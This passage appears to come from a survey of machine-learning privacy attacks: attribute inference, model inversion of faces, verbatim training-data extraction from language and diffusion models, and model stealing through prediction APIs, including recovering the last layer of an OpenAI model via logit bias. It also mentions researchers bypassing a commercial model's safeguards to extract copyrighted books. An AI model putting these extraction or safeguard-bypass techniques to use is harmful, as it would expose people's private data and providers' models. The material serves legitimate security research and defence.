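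Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, examined how much depends on this. (They call the warfarin attack attribute inference and keep "model inversion" for the reconstruction of faces, a common usage today.) In one experiment they trained a neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had undergone. The attacker knew everything except ethnicity about 10,000 of these patients and had to name the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic, so random picks would be right about 28% of the time. The table shows how many of the 100 picks were correct, by the number of other patients' complete records the attacker had.

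| Attacker's method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Imputation and queries to the model | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| Imputation and the model's internals | 64 | 51 | 50 |

With 5,000 records, access to the model made no real difference. With fewer records, queries seemed to help a little, but most of the gains were within the margin of error. White-box access helped a great deal. Jayaraman and Evans used the neurons whose activity was most closely related to ethnicity as a detector, which was still right half the time when the attacker had only 50 records.

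They concluded that earlier attacks of this type, including the one from 2014, do not seem to learn anything from the model that an attacker couldn't learn without it. For the warfarin attack, this goes beyond their evidence. They tested later attacks, including one that its inventors had reported to be better than the 2014 algorithm, and they used hospital and census data. The tests behind this claim also gave the attacker thousands of records, and their own table shows that a model can be more useful to an attacker who has few.

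Their experiments with differential privacy seem to contradict the 2014 results. At ε = 1, the attack on the network's internals worked about as well as before, and equally well on people outside the training data. In the warfarin study, the same ε had almost stopped the attack, probably because the noise did more damage there. With only 2,644 patients, the noise spoiled the relation between gene and dose, which is also why the simulated patients had more strokes. With 50,000 census records, the private network predicted incomes as accurately as the ordinary one, and the relations an attacker needs also survived.

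If this is right, better private training methods will not stop people from guessing genotypes with a good dosing model, but they can still limit what the model reveals because a patient's own record was in the training data. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) returns to the warfarin data with this narrower aim. It compares the models that would result if one patient's record contained each of the three VKORC1 genotypes, and measures how well an attacker could tell which one he has. Moderate noise in the coefficients gave meaningful protection while keeping the error in the predicted doses acceptable. Anyone who knows the patient's dose can still run the model with each genotype and compare the predictions with that dose.

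Jayaraman and Evans point out that it makes no difference to the patient whether a correct guess came from her own record or from other people's. But the source affects what she can do about it. She can refuse to let researchers use her record, which removes the risk that comes from taking part. Refusing doesn't protect her from a model trained on other people, and only those who publish the model can limit what it reveals about her.

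This also makes the attack hard to place in the 2011 classification. It is an exploratory attack on confidentiality, but Huang and colleagues had described the privacy category in terms of a system's users and the information used to train it. The 853 validation patients were not users of the dosing model, and their records were not used to train it. They are therefore not victims under either description, although the attacker guessed their genotypes almost as well as those of the training patients.

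## Recovering survey answers and faces from confidence scores, 2015

In 2015 Matthew Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart, who had all worked on the warfarin study, applied model inversion to commercial prediction services. Their attacker is an ordinary client who uses the interface as offered, without help from the provider. The attacker does not have the training records or any similar records.

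The 2014 algorithm tries every possible value of the missing feature. On survey data, it produced too many false positives. It can't run on photographs, because the unknown features are 10,304 pixels, each of which can take any value between 0 and 1. Fredrikson and colleagues got better results on both by using confidence scores.

They contrasted their work with the Berkeley classification of 2006 but did not mention the privacy category of 2011.

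### Survey answers from decision trees

BigML's gallery contained decision trees that other users had trained on two surveys of Americans. The news site FiveThirtyEight commissioned one in 2014 to find out whether people's taste in steak is related to their taste for risk. It asked 553 people questions that included whether they had ever cheated on their partner. The other data came from part of the General Social Survey, a long-running study of US residents, and included whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. After dropping people with missing answers, Fredrikson and colleagues had 332 people from the steak survey and 16,127 from the General Social Survey. The survey data were public, so they could check every guess.

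The attacker knows most of a person's survey answers and wants to learn the sensitive one. With black-box access, he runs the tree with each possible answer filled in and weights each result by how often the tree errs and how common that answer is. With white-box access, he also sees how many training records reached the end of each branch. The tree's confidence scores are calculated from these counts, which show how answers go together. For example, the counts can show how common infidelity is among smokers in their thirties, whereas the overall frequency of "yes" only shows how common it is among all respondents.

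To use the counts, the attacker finds the branches that fit everything he knows about the person. For each possible answer to the missing question, he adds up the share of training records in the branches that agree with it. He also takes into account how common the answer is overall, and picks the answer that comes out ahead. If nine matching records lie on the branch for people who have cheated and one on the branch for people who haven't, he will probably guess "yes". (Read literally, the printed formula contains two sums that cancel, so the exact weighting is uncertain.)

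The table gives the results in percent. Precision is the share of the attacker's "yes" guesses that are right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" answers that the attacker finds.

| Method | Infidelity: precision | Recall | Accuracy | X-rated films: precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 100 | 21.1 | 86.4 | 100 | 0.7 | 80.3 |
| Black-box attack | 85.7 | 21.1 | 85.8 | 38.8 | 1.0 | 80.0 |
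| Always guessing "no" | 0 | 0 | 82.9 | 0 | 0 | 82.0 |
| Tree trained to predict the answer | 100 | 98.6 | 99.8 | 61.5 | 2.3 | 80.3 |

The percentages for the steak survey imply that 57 people had admitted cheating. The white-box attack found 12 of them and accused nobody falsely, so a blackmailer could rely on every name, although the attack missed the other 45. The black-box attack also found 12, but falsely accused two people who had said "no".

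On the question about films, the white-box attack found only about 20 of some 2,900 people and was less accurate than always guessing "no". Those figures can't all describe the same people, because an attack that never wrongly guesses "yes" gets every "no" right and so can't be less accurate than always guessing "no". The attack still left nearly everyone's answer hidden.

The perfect precision applies to people whose records were used to train the tree. To compare them with outsiders, Fredrikson and colleagues trained 100 trees of their own on random halves of the data. Precision was up to 70 percentage points higher for people in the training half, and recall up to 20 points higher. In the warfarin study, the corresponding difference in accuracy was about 3 points out of 22. The objection that inversion only applies general facts about a population is therefore much weaker here. The gap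 between the two groups probably arises because the counts include the victim's own record, and there may be few others at the end of a long branch.

### Faces by gradient descent

A face recognition model takes a photograph and returns a confidence score for each person it was trained to recognize. An attacker who has the name of one of these people and wants to see their face searches for the image that gets the highest score for that name.

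He starts with a black image, x, and calculates the gradient, which shows for every pixel how much a slight change in brightness would raise or lower the score. He then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that helps, and repeats. In symbols, each step is

x ← x − λ∇c(x), with c(x) = 1 − f(x)

where f(x) is the model's score for the chosen name, ∇c(x) is the gradient of the cost c, and λ sets the size of the step. Fredrikson and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and stopped after 5,000 steps, or earlier if the cost had stopped falling. This is gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. In training, the photographs stay fixed and the parameters change. In the attack, the parameters stay fixed and the photograph changes.

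The simplest model they attacked was softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two answers. It holds one weight for every pixel and person, and each step moves the image in the direction

w − Σ pₖwₖ

where w is the target's list of weights, wₖ is the list for person k, and pₖ is that person's current score. The attack adds the target's weights to the image and subtracts an average of everyone's. A person's weights tend to be high where her photographs are brighter than other people's, so something like her face appears after a few steps.

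The photographs came from a database that AT&T had collected in Cambridge, with ten black-and-white pictures of each of 40 people. Fredrikson and colleagues trained three networks on seven pictures of each person and kept the other three pictures for validation.

| Network | Hidden layers | Errors on validation photos | Attack time per face | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | None | 7.5% | 1.4 seconds | 5.6 |
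| Multilayer perceptron | One, with 3,000 units | 4.2% | 21.6 minutes | 3,096 |
| Stacked denoising autoencoder | Two, with 1,000 and 300 units | 3.3% | 11.5 minutes | 4,729 |

The autoencoder compresses each image into a shorter description. For this network, the attacker searched these descriptions instead of the pixels, and filtered each candidate image to remove noise and sharpen it.

To test whether the reconstructed faces were recognizable, Fredrikson and colleagues hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a reconstructed face next to five photographs and had to pick the same person or answer that the person wasn't there. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. For softmax regression, the workers were right 75% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as more than 80%.) Three workers judged each case,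 and when the right person was among the five, at least two of them picked that person up to 87% of the time.

Skilled workers were right in nearly 95% of cases, but Fredrikson and colleagues counted workers as skilled only if they had completed at least five of the tasks and got at least 75% of them right. Selecting workers for their high scores and then reporting those scores makes the attack look better than it is, so 75% is the fairer figure.

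Inverting the two networks with hidden layers produced a faint outline and a blur, but workers still matched these images correctly at least twice as often as chance. Jia wrote in *The Secret Revealer* that earlier attempts to invert even simple neural networks had produced nothing convincing.

These run times assume white-box access, since the attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate the gradient directly. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and watching the score, which takes about two queries per pixel, or some 20,600 per step. For softmax regression, the attack still took only about a minute and produced images that looked identical to the white-box ones. For the larger networks, each query took about 70 milliseconds, so one step would take 24 minutes. A whole face would require 64 to 97 million queries, taking 50 to 80 days and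 costing $6,400 to $9,700 at Amazon's 2015 price.

Later papers disagree about how to label the attack. *Robust Privacy* (2026) credits it with recovering faces through black-box access, while *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) calls it white-box. Each description fits part of the experiment, but an attacker who could only send queries could easily recover faces only from the simplest of the three networks. Fredrikson and colleagues had trained all three themselves. They noted that commercial face recognition services commonly returned scores too, but did not report recovering a face from any such service.

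### Rounding and other defences

The black-box attack depends on the many decimal places in the confidence scores that prediction services returned. If brightening a pixel moves the score from 0.0312 to 0.0313, the attacker knows which way to adjust that pixel. If the service rounds scores to the nearest 0.05, both come back as 0.05 and the attacker can't tell.

Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding the scores from softmax regression. With scores rounded to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognizable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all. The model chose among 40 people, so the score for a black image probably starts near 1/40, or 0.025. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns that score, and the score of every similar image, into zero.

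They also found that controlling where the sensitive question appears in a decision tree could help defend against the attack. When the tree for the steak survey used the infidelity question first, its predictions were most accurate, and the attack was only 1% more accurate than always guessing "no". This result comes from one survey, and the best position could be different in another.

Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested either defence against an attacker who knew about it and changed his method. Rounding doesn't protect a model that an attacker has downloaded, and a black-box attacker may be able to copy the model through queries and invert the copy. He may not need scores at all. *Robust Privacy* describes a later attack by Mostafa Kahla and co-authors that uses only labels. It makes small changes to an image and records when the label changes, which shows roughly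 in which direction to move. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes another that estimates the missing scores from an image's distance to the decision boundary. Lowd and Meek's spammer had measured a filter's weights in much the same way. A label is the most heavily rounded form of a score, so rounding can make inversion harder but can't be relied on to prevent it.

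### A person or an average

Shokri and colleagues objected that the face attack produces an average of the features that characterize a class, not a photograph from the training data. In face recognition each class is one person, so the average looks like that person. In most other models a class contains many different people or things, and the average may not look like any of them.

They demonstrated this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. The attack produced ten images, none of which showed a recognizable object, let alone a particular training picture. The argument doesn't depend on this one network. Against a hospital model that sorts patients into "high risk" and "low risk", the attack would at best produce a fictional patient typical of the high-risk group.

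The objection is right about how the attack works, and it rules out most models as targets, but it makes less difference to someone in a face recognition database. A stranger who has her name and the model can find out roughly what she looks like, and it hardly matters to her whether the picture matches a particular photograph. The Mechanical Turk workers were matching the reconstructions to photographs that the networks had not been trained on. Unlike the warfarin patients, she can prevent the attack by keeping her pictures out of the training data, because the model then has no score for her name.

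Surveys still disagree about what the 2015 attacks recovered. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, found no accepted definition of data reconstruction, and repeated the objection that inversion yields only one representative example per class. *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats model inversion and data reconstruction as two names for one attack. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists the 2015 paper among attacks that recover individual samples, although Shokri and colleagues had specifically denied that it recovered them.

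### Inversion with image generators

Newer attacks on face recognition use an image generator trained on public photographs. The attacker searches among the generator's inputs instead of among pixels, so every candidate looks like a real face. The resulting images are much sharper than those of 2015, but they can show the wrong person.

Researchers usually measure an attack's success by training a second classifier on the same private photographs and checking whether it assigns the reconstruction to the right name. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, showed that this test is unreliable. They re-examined 27 combinations of attack, model and data by asking Gemini 2.0, a Google model, whether each reconstruction showed the same person (or, in a few combinations, the same dog breed) as four real photographs. Some attacks had scored above 90% on the usual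 test, but none reached 80% on the new one. In one case the success rate fell from 91% to 28%.

But features that don't resemble the person can still raise a classifier's score, and they often raise the second classifier's score too. In one experiment, the second classifier accepted 89% of the reconstructions that did not show the right person. When Ho and colleagues gave it photographs of random strangers, it classified fewer than 1% of them as the person named. The Mechanical Turk test of 2015 was small, but it measured whether people could recognize a face.

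Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, worried instead that researchers underestimate leaks by testing defences against attacks that don't adapt. They changed the quantity that a standard attack optimizes and made its steps ten times larger. On one set of celebrity photographs, measured success rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, depending on the model. The largest increase was against a defence that had seemed to hold the attack to 10.5% success, where the adapted attack reached 69.2%.

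These two findings are compatible. The defences may be weaker than they had appeared, and Smith and colleagues' percentages may still be too high, because they also counted successes with classifiers. They showed how much the result depends on the classifier by scoring the same reconstructions from one model with two classifiers, which gave 43% and 90%. Their attacker has white-box access, a large supply of similar photographs and an image generator, far more than a client of a black-box service had in 2015. White-box access may matter less now, however, since *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* reports that black-box attacks with generators can outperform white-box ones.

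### Extracting training data word for word

Models that generate text or images create a more direct risk, because they can output a training example itself. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes training-data extraction, which recovers an exact passage, from inversion, which reconstructs a "fuzzy" representative of a class. The difference matters more for a phone number, which is useless with two wrong digits, than for a face, which may still be recognizable when blurred.

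Researchers attacked GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the web. They had the model generate a large amount of text and picked out passages to which it assigned an unusually high probability compared with a reference, such as another language model. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were word-for-word training text. One passage contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The attack needed only black-box access, but the attacker had to be able to see the probability the model assigned to a passage.

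Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 had memorized some passages completely, including some that appeared in only one document, even though it was hardly overfitted. Its average error was only about 10% lower on training text than on new text, and many people had assumed that a model with such a small gap could not have memorized much.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, did the same with image generators. They generated 500 images from each of the captions of the 350,000 most frequently duplicated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular open model. Among the resulting 175 million images, they found near-copies of 109 training pictures, more than half of which showed a recognizable person. They did not count a generated portrait of Barack Obama because it was not close to any single training picture. They noted,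 however, that such portraits could still harm someone's privacy. By this standard, the faces recovered in 2015 would not count as extraction either.

Researchers later began to count near-matches as memorized text, which brought extraction closer to inversion, as Ishihara (2023) observed in *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models*.

By 2026 much of the interest had moved from private records to copyright. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. After bypassing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, they recovered almost the entire text of two copyrighted books from it, but most of their experiments yielded 10% of a book or less. They also mention a German ruling, then under appeal, that a memorized work inside a model can itself be an infringing copy.

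As with inversion, researchers now argue about what counts as a successful extraction. A good language model can complete a common phrase that it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training text with similar text from after the model's training. They gave OLMo 2, an open model, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly for ten tokens (words or pieces of words). It did so for 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the new ones, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were probably just good predictions.

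*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another paper from 2026, reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after additional training. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) rejected that figure because it counts matches of only five words (the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words) and because the prompts contained detailed summaries of the text to be recovered. He published his criticism after people preparing copyright lawsuits asked him about the paper. He accepts that the paper also contains genuine extractions, some hundreds of words long, and finds it plausible that additional training could expose far more memorized text than anyone has found.

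## Copying models through Amazon's and BigML's prediction services, 2016

The attacks of 2014 and 2015 used models to learn about people. In August 2016, Tramèr and colleagues presented attacks that copy the model itself at the USENIX Security conference. One of the colleagues, Thomas Ristenpart, had also worked on the face attack. The attacker can query a model but doesn't know its parameters or training data, and tries to build a second model that gives the same answers.

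### Motives and measures

Tramèr and colleagues list three reasons for copying a model. First, the attacker may want to avoid charges. Someone who needs a million predictions can buy a few thousand, build a copy and run it without paying for the rest. The model's owner loses income, and so does the provider if it was relying on prediction fees to pay for the training. Second, the attacker may want to learn about the training data, because model inversion works much better with white-box access, which the copy provides. Third, the attacker may want to evade the model, like Lowd and Meek's spammer.

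The new case was copying a model to avoid paying for predictions. It fits no category in the 2011 classification, and later classifications differ on whether it is a privacy attack.

To say how good a copy is, Tramèr and colleagues count how often it disagrees with the original:

R = (inputs on which the two models give different labels) / (inputs tried)

"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" measures how often the copied model disagrees with the original on two sets of inputs. The test error uses real records that the owner kept out of training. The uniform error uses 10,000 random points from the whole range of possible inputs, including cases that hardly ever occur, such as a three-year-old with eleven earlier hospital admissions. Mistakes on such cases matter little to a customer who wants free predictions, but they may matter to a spammer who deliberately writes strange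 messages.

Both measures compare the copy's answers with the original model's, whether or not the original is correct. If the original misclassifies a patient and the copy classifies her correctly, that counts as an error in the copy.

### Solving for the weights of a logistic regression

A logistic regression with two possible answers returns the score f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β))). Dividing the score by one minus the score gives e^(w·x + β), and taking the logarithm leaves

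ln( f(x) / (1 − f(x)) ) = w·x + β

The left side is the log-odds, which the attacker can calculate from the score. The right side is a weighted sum. Because he chose x, each query gives him one linear equation in which only the weights and β are unknown. A model with d features has d weights and one β, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them.

Suppose the hidden weights are 2 and −1 and β is 0.5. The attacker sends three inputs:

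| Input | Score returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting 0.5 from the other two log-odds gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and he has the whole model.

The queries are suitable if none of the equations follows from the others. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would not work, because they reveal only that the two weights add up to 1. Random inputs almost never have this problem. The attacker also doesn't need to see one answer before choosing the next input, so he can send all his queries at once.

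Lowd and Meek's spammer saw only labels, and so needed many queries for each weight and learned only the ratios between weights. An attacker who sees confidence scores can recover the actual values with one query per unknown parameter.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on six logistic regressions and copied each one perfectly by both measures. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the size of the training set. A customer could therefore have a provider train a model on millions of records and then copy it by buying a hundred predictions.

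### Small neural networks

When a model chooses among more than two classes, each query returns one score per class and so gives several equations. Tramèr and colleagues treated these as non-linear equations. To solve them, they started from arbitrary parameters and repeatedly adjusted them to shrink the difference between the copy's scores and the service's. Engineers train such models in the same way, but use the true labels instead of another model's scores.

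Their example was a model that predicts a person's race, in five categories, from census records. The softmax regression had 530 parameters, and 530 queries produced a copy that agreed with it on every tested input. (Fewer should be enough. In a softmax regression the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' scores is again a plain weighted sum, so with 105 features, 106 suitable queries determine all the answers.)

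The same method works on a neural network, but with less certainty. The network used for the census records had one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 parameters.

| Queries | Agreement on real records | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

One query per parameter was no longer enough for a near-perfect copy, because the adjustments can stop at parameters that fit the answers well but not exactly. Five queries per parameter brought the agreement between the copy and the original above 99.9%. The calculation took a minute and a half on a laptop.

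This network was tiny even for 2016. The multilayer perceptron that Fredrikson and colleagues had trained on faces had more than 30 million parameters, and Tramèr and colleagues did not try to copy anything that large.

### Finding the paths of a decision tree

Equation-solving fails on decision trees because a tree's score stays the same when an input changes slightly, then jumps when the input crosses into another branch. Tramèr and colleagues used these jumps. BigML reported scores to five decimal places, which was often precise enough to identify the branch that produced a score.

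Suppose a hospital's tree asks about age and smoking. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker asks about a fifty-year-old smoker and gets "yes" with a score of 0.81443. He uses this combination as the name of the branch.
2. He changes only the age. At 0 and at 100 the score is different, so the tree must have a cut-off on either side of 50. He looks for each one by halving the interval again and again, which takes about six queries per cut-off if a whole year is precise enough. He finds that the score stays the same from 41 to 60.
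3. He changes only the smoking habit, and the score changes. The branch is therefore for smokers aged 41 to 60.
4. Each change that produced a new score has led him into another branch, which he explores in the same way until he finds no more.

The method can fail when two branches have the same label and score, because the attacker may mistake them for a single branch and miss the question that separates them. A tree that used the steak survey to predict how people like their meat cooked had 193 branches but only 28 different combinations of label and score. The copy matched the tree's predictions on 92% of real records and 86% of random inputs.

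As a convenience to customers, BigML accepted queries with blank features, which made its decision trees easier to copy. The service followed the tree as far as it could and returned the score at that point, along with a list of the features involved, including the one the tree would test next. An attacker who sends an empty query therefore learns which feature the tree tests first. Filling in that feature reveals the next one, and the attacker can work down the tree this way. After 4,013 such queries, the copy of the steak tree matched the original on all tested inputs. For a tree trained on tax records, the method reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

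Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions of the attack on eight trees that other users had published in BigML's gallery. They downloaded the trees and queried them on their own computers. With blank features allowed, five copies matched the originals on every input tested, and the other three agreed on more than 99.6% of inputs. Without blanks, the copy of a spam-detection tree agreed with the original on every random input but on only 87% of real emails. Real emails are probably a small part of the possible inputs, so a random sample can miss them completely.

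### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues tested the attacks on real services by training models on public data in their own accounts and then copying them through the ordinary prediction interface. They put a decision tree for rating loan applicants on BigML as a black-box model and used a second account to extract it. They informed the affected providers in February 2016.

| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
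|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, income from census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, loan risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. The two attacks on Amazon cost 7 and 15 cents. Most of the time went on waiting for the services to answer. (The paper describes the online attack on BigML only for the loan tree. The steak figure is identical to the one for the downloaded tree, so that attack may not have run online.)

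The attack copied the digits model by solving equations. The model had ten classes and 64 features, giving 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, and the attack used one query for each unknown. The income model was harder to copy because Amazon processed the inputs before they reached the model. By default, it divided each numeric feature into bins that held equal numbers of training records and gave each bin its own weight, so an attacker had to know the bins to write down the equations.

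An attacker can find the bin boundaries by changing one feature slowly and watching for the score to jump. The boundaries also reveal something about the training data. If age is divided into four bins with equal numbers of people and the boundaries are at 31, 44 and 58, then a quarter of the people in the data were under 31. Amazon's service made the weights easier to find because it accepted incomplete queries and treated missing features as zero. A query with only one feature filled in therefore gives an equation with one unknown weight.

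Amazon's documentation did not explain all of this processing. Tramèr and colleagues guessed how it worked, built a copy based on that guess and checked whether the copy agreed with the service. An attacker can test any number of guesses against the same answers without sending more queries.

These experiments show that the services leaked models of the kinds they sold, under conditions that somewhat favored the attacker. He knew or could guess the type of model he was copying, and on BigML he could look up the type and range of every feature, as a real customer could. The small size of the models is a more serious limitation. A logistic regression with a few hundred weights takes little effort to copy and often little to train, and the owner's main investment is more likely to be in the data.

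### From the copy to the training data

Extracting a model can also reveal some of its training data. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with kernel logistic regression, which classifies a new case by comparing it with stored training records. Those records are part of the model, so they are among the unknowns in the attacker's equations. In one test, the model stored 20 images of handwritten digits, and solving the equations produced recognizable versions of them. When a second model stored all 1,257 training images and the attacker assumed only ten, the attack recovered what looked like an average image of each digit. None of the prediction services offered this type of model, so the result was a warning to anyone considering it.

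Tramèr and colleagues also copied the softmax regression that Fredrikson and colleagues had trained on 40 faces. Inverting the copy produced faces that looked the same as those from the original. Copying the model took 41,216 queries, about a twentieth of what Tramèr and colleagues estimated for recovering all 40 faces through the black-box interface. Their estimate was based on 20,600 queries per face, enough for only one step of the search. The white-box search had taken five or six steps on average, so the real saving was probably larger.

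### Removing or rounding the scores

The obvious defence is to return only labels. The table shows the average number of queries used to copy a model with and without scores, and how often the copy agreed with the original.

| Target | With scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (100%) | 827 (over 99%) |
| Softmax regression, several classes | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
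| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (about 99%) |

For the regressions, the method that Tramèr and colleagues call adaptive retraining worked best at these budgets. The attacker trains a rough copy on the labels of random inputs, finds the inputs for which the copy's predictions are least certain, queries the service on those, and trains again. This concentrates the queries near the decision boundary, where they are most informative. Lowd and Meek's older method was more precise on two-class models if the attacker could make about 2,050 queries. On neural networks, choosing the queries carefully made little difference.

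Hiding the scores made the attack up to 100 times more expensive, but at Amazon's prices 26,000 queries cost $2.60 and 108,200 cost about $11. The defence works mainly against people who want to save money, since copying the model saves nothing for someone who needs fewer than 108,200 predictions. It does little to stop someone who wants to get past a fraud detector. Tramèr and colleagues did not test whether labels alone are enough to copy a decision tree.

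Rounding the scores makes it harder to reconstruct faces, but it does less to stop an attacker from copying a model. If the service in the example with weights 2 and −1 rounds its scores to two decimal places, it returns 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. The attacker then calculates weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a β of 0.49, which are still very close to the true values. In the experiments with softmax regression, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference, and rounding to two or three weakened the attack but left it far better than one that used only labels. Most classification trees were harder to copy when scores were rounded to three or four places, because more branches then shared the same score.

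Differential privacy doesn't help prevent model extraction, because it protects the training records and not the parameters. Tramèr and colleagues gave the example of a training algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The algorithm is perfectly private, but anyone can copy the resulting model with a few queries. They suggested that a service might instead apply the same kind of guarantee to the parameters, but left open how this would work.

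### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, later distinguished a copy's accuracy, how often it gives the true answer, from its fidelity, how often it gives the same answer as the original. Tramèr and colleagues had measured only fidelity. Suppose a hospital's yes-or-no model is correct for 80% of new patients. A copy with perfect fidelity makes the same mistakes, so it is also correct for 80%. A copy that is correct for 90% is more useful, but it can agree with the original on at most 90% of patients.

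A thief who wants to use or sell the model cares about accuracy, but an attacker preparing another attack needs fidelity, because he studies the copy to learn how the original will behave. Jagielski and colleagues call this second motive reconnaissance.

The most demanding realistic goal is a functionally equivalent copy, which agrees with the original on every possible input. An attacker usually can't recover the exact parameters of a neural network, however many queries he sends. In a common type of network, doubling all the weights going into a hidden unit and halving the weights coming out leaves every answer unchanged, so the attacker can't tell from the answers which version the owner has.

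Training a copy on the original's answers produced good accuracy but poor fidelity. In one experiment, the attacker had a large collection of unlabeled pictures of house numbers and asked the target about only 250 of them. The copy was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the target. But the starting parameters and the order of the training examples are random. When Jagielski and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures of clothing with the same settings, the networks agreed on only 93.4% of new pictures and 60% of random inputs. Fixing every random choice they could control raised agreement on new pictures to only 93.7%, because graphics processors introduce small differences.

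These percentages come from one collection of pictures. Tramèr and colleagues had reached more than 99.9% on their much smaller network by fitting precise scores. To copy a model more closely, Jagielski and colleagues calculated the weights directly. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type, moving the input in a straight line changes the output at a constant rate until a hidden unit switches on or off, which changes the slope. The attacker varies the input to find these points and calculates each unit's weights from the change in slope. This requires scores with far more decimal places than a typical service returns.

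The terms have lasted, with some variation. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) sorts attacks by accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence, while other authors use "fidelity" to mean functional equivalence.

### One layer of a commercial language model

By the 2020s the most valuable models were language models, which were too large for an attacker to copy all their parameters. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could still recover the last layer.

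A language model processes a text into a list of h numbers, where h is typically a few thousand. The last layer turns this list into one score for each token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Every score is a weighted sum of the same h numbers. If an attacker collects the full list of scores for many different texts, each list after the first h is a weighted sum of earlier ones. He can therefore find h, the width of the model, by counting the independent lists. He can also recover the last layer's weights from the same data, except for a mixing of the columns that the scores alone can't determine.

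OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of tokens they chose. An attacker could push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a reference token, then read off their probabilities and subtract the boost. Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed the figure and asked them not to publish it. They had OpenAI's permission, and did not extract that model's last layer.

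OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than one layer, and no immediate practical use for the one they had recovered. Their attack is still the closest successor to the equation-solving attack. It recovered actual parameters from a widely used product through two convenient features that nobody had considered dangerous. The researchers left open whether such attacks are a greater threat than distillation, which anyone with ordinary black-box access can attempt.

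### Distillation

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors described it under this name in 2015 as a way to compress large networks, and companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The retraining attacks of 2016 work in much the same way, with the main difference that the teacher's owner has not agreed to them.

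To recover a model's parameters, an attacker needs enough equations to determine their values. Distillation trains a student model on the teacher's outputs without recovering the teacher's parameters. The student can differ from the teacher in design and size, and it may already have learned a great deal from its own training. It can learn from written answers without the teacher's confidence scores, and the number of queries depends on the skill the developers want to teach. In Jagielski and colleagues' terms, the goal is accuracy on certain tasks. A distilled student therefore reveals little about the teacher's internal workings, but it can compete with the teacher for customers.

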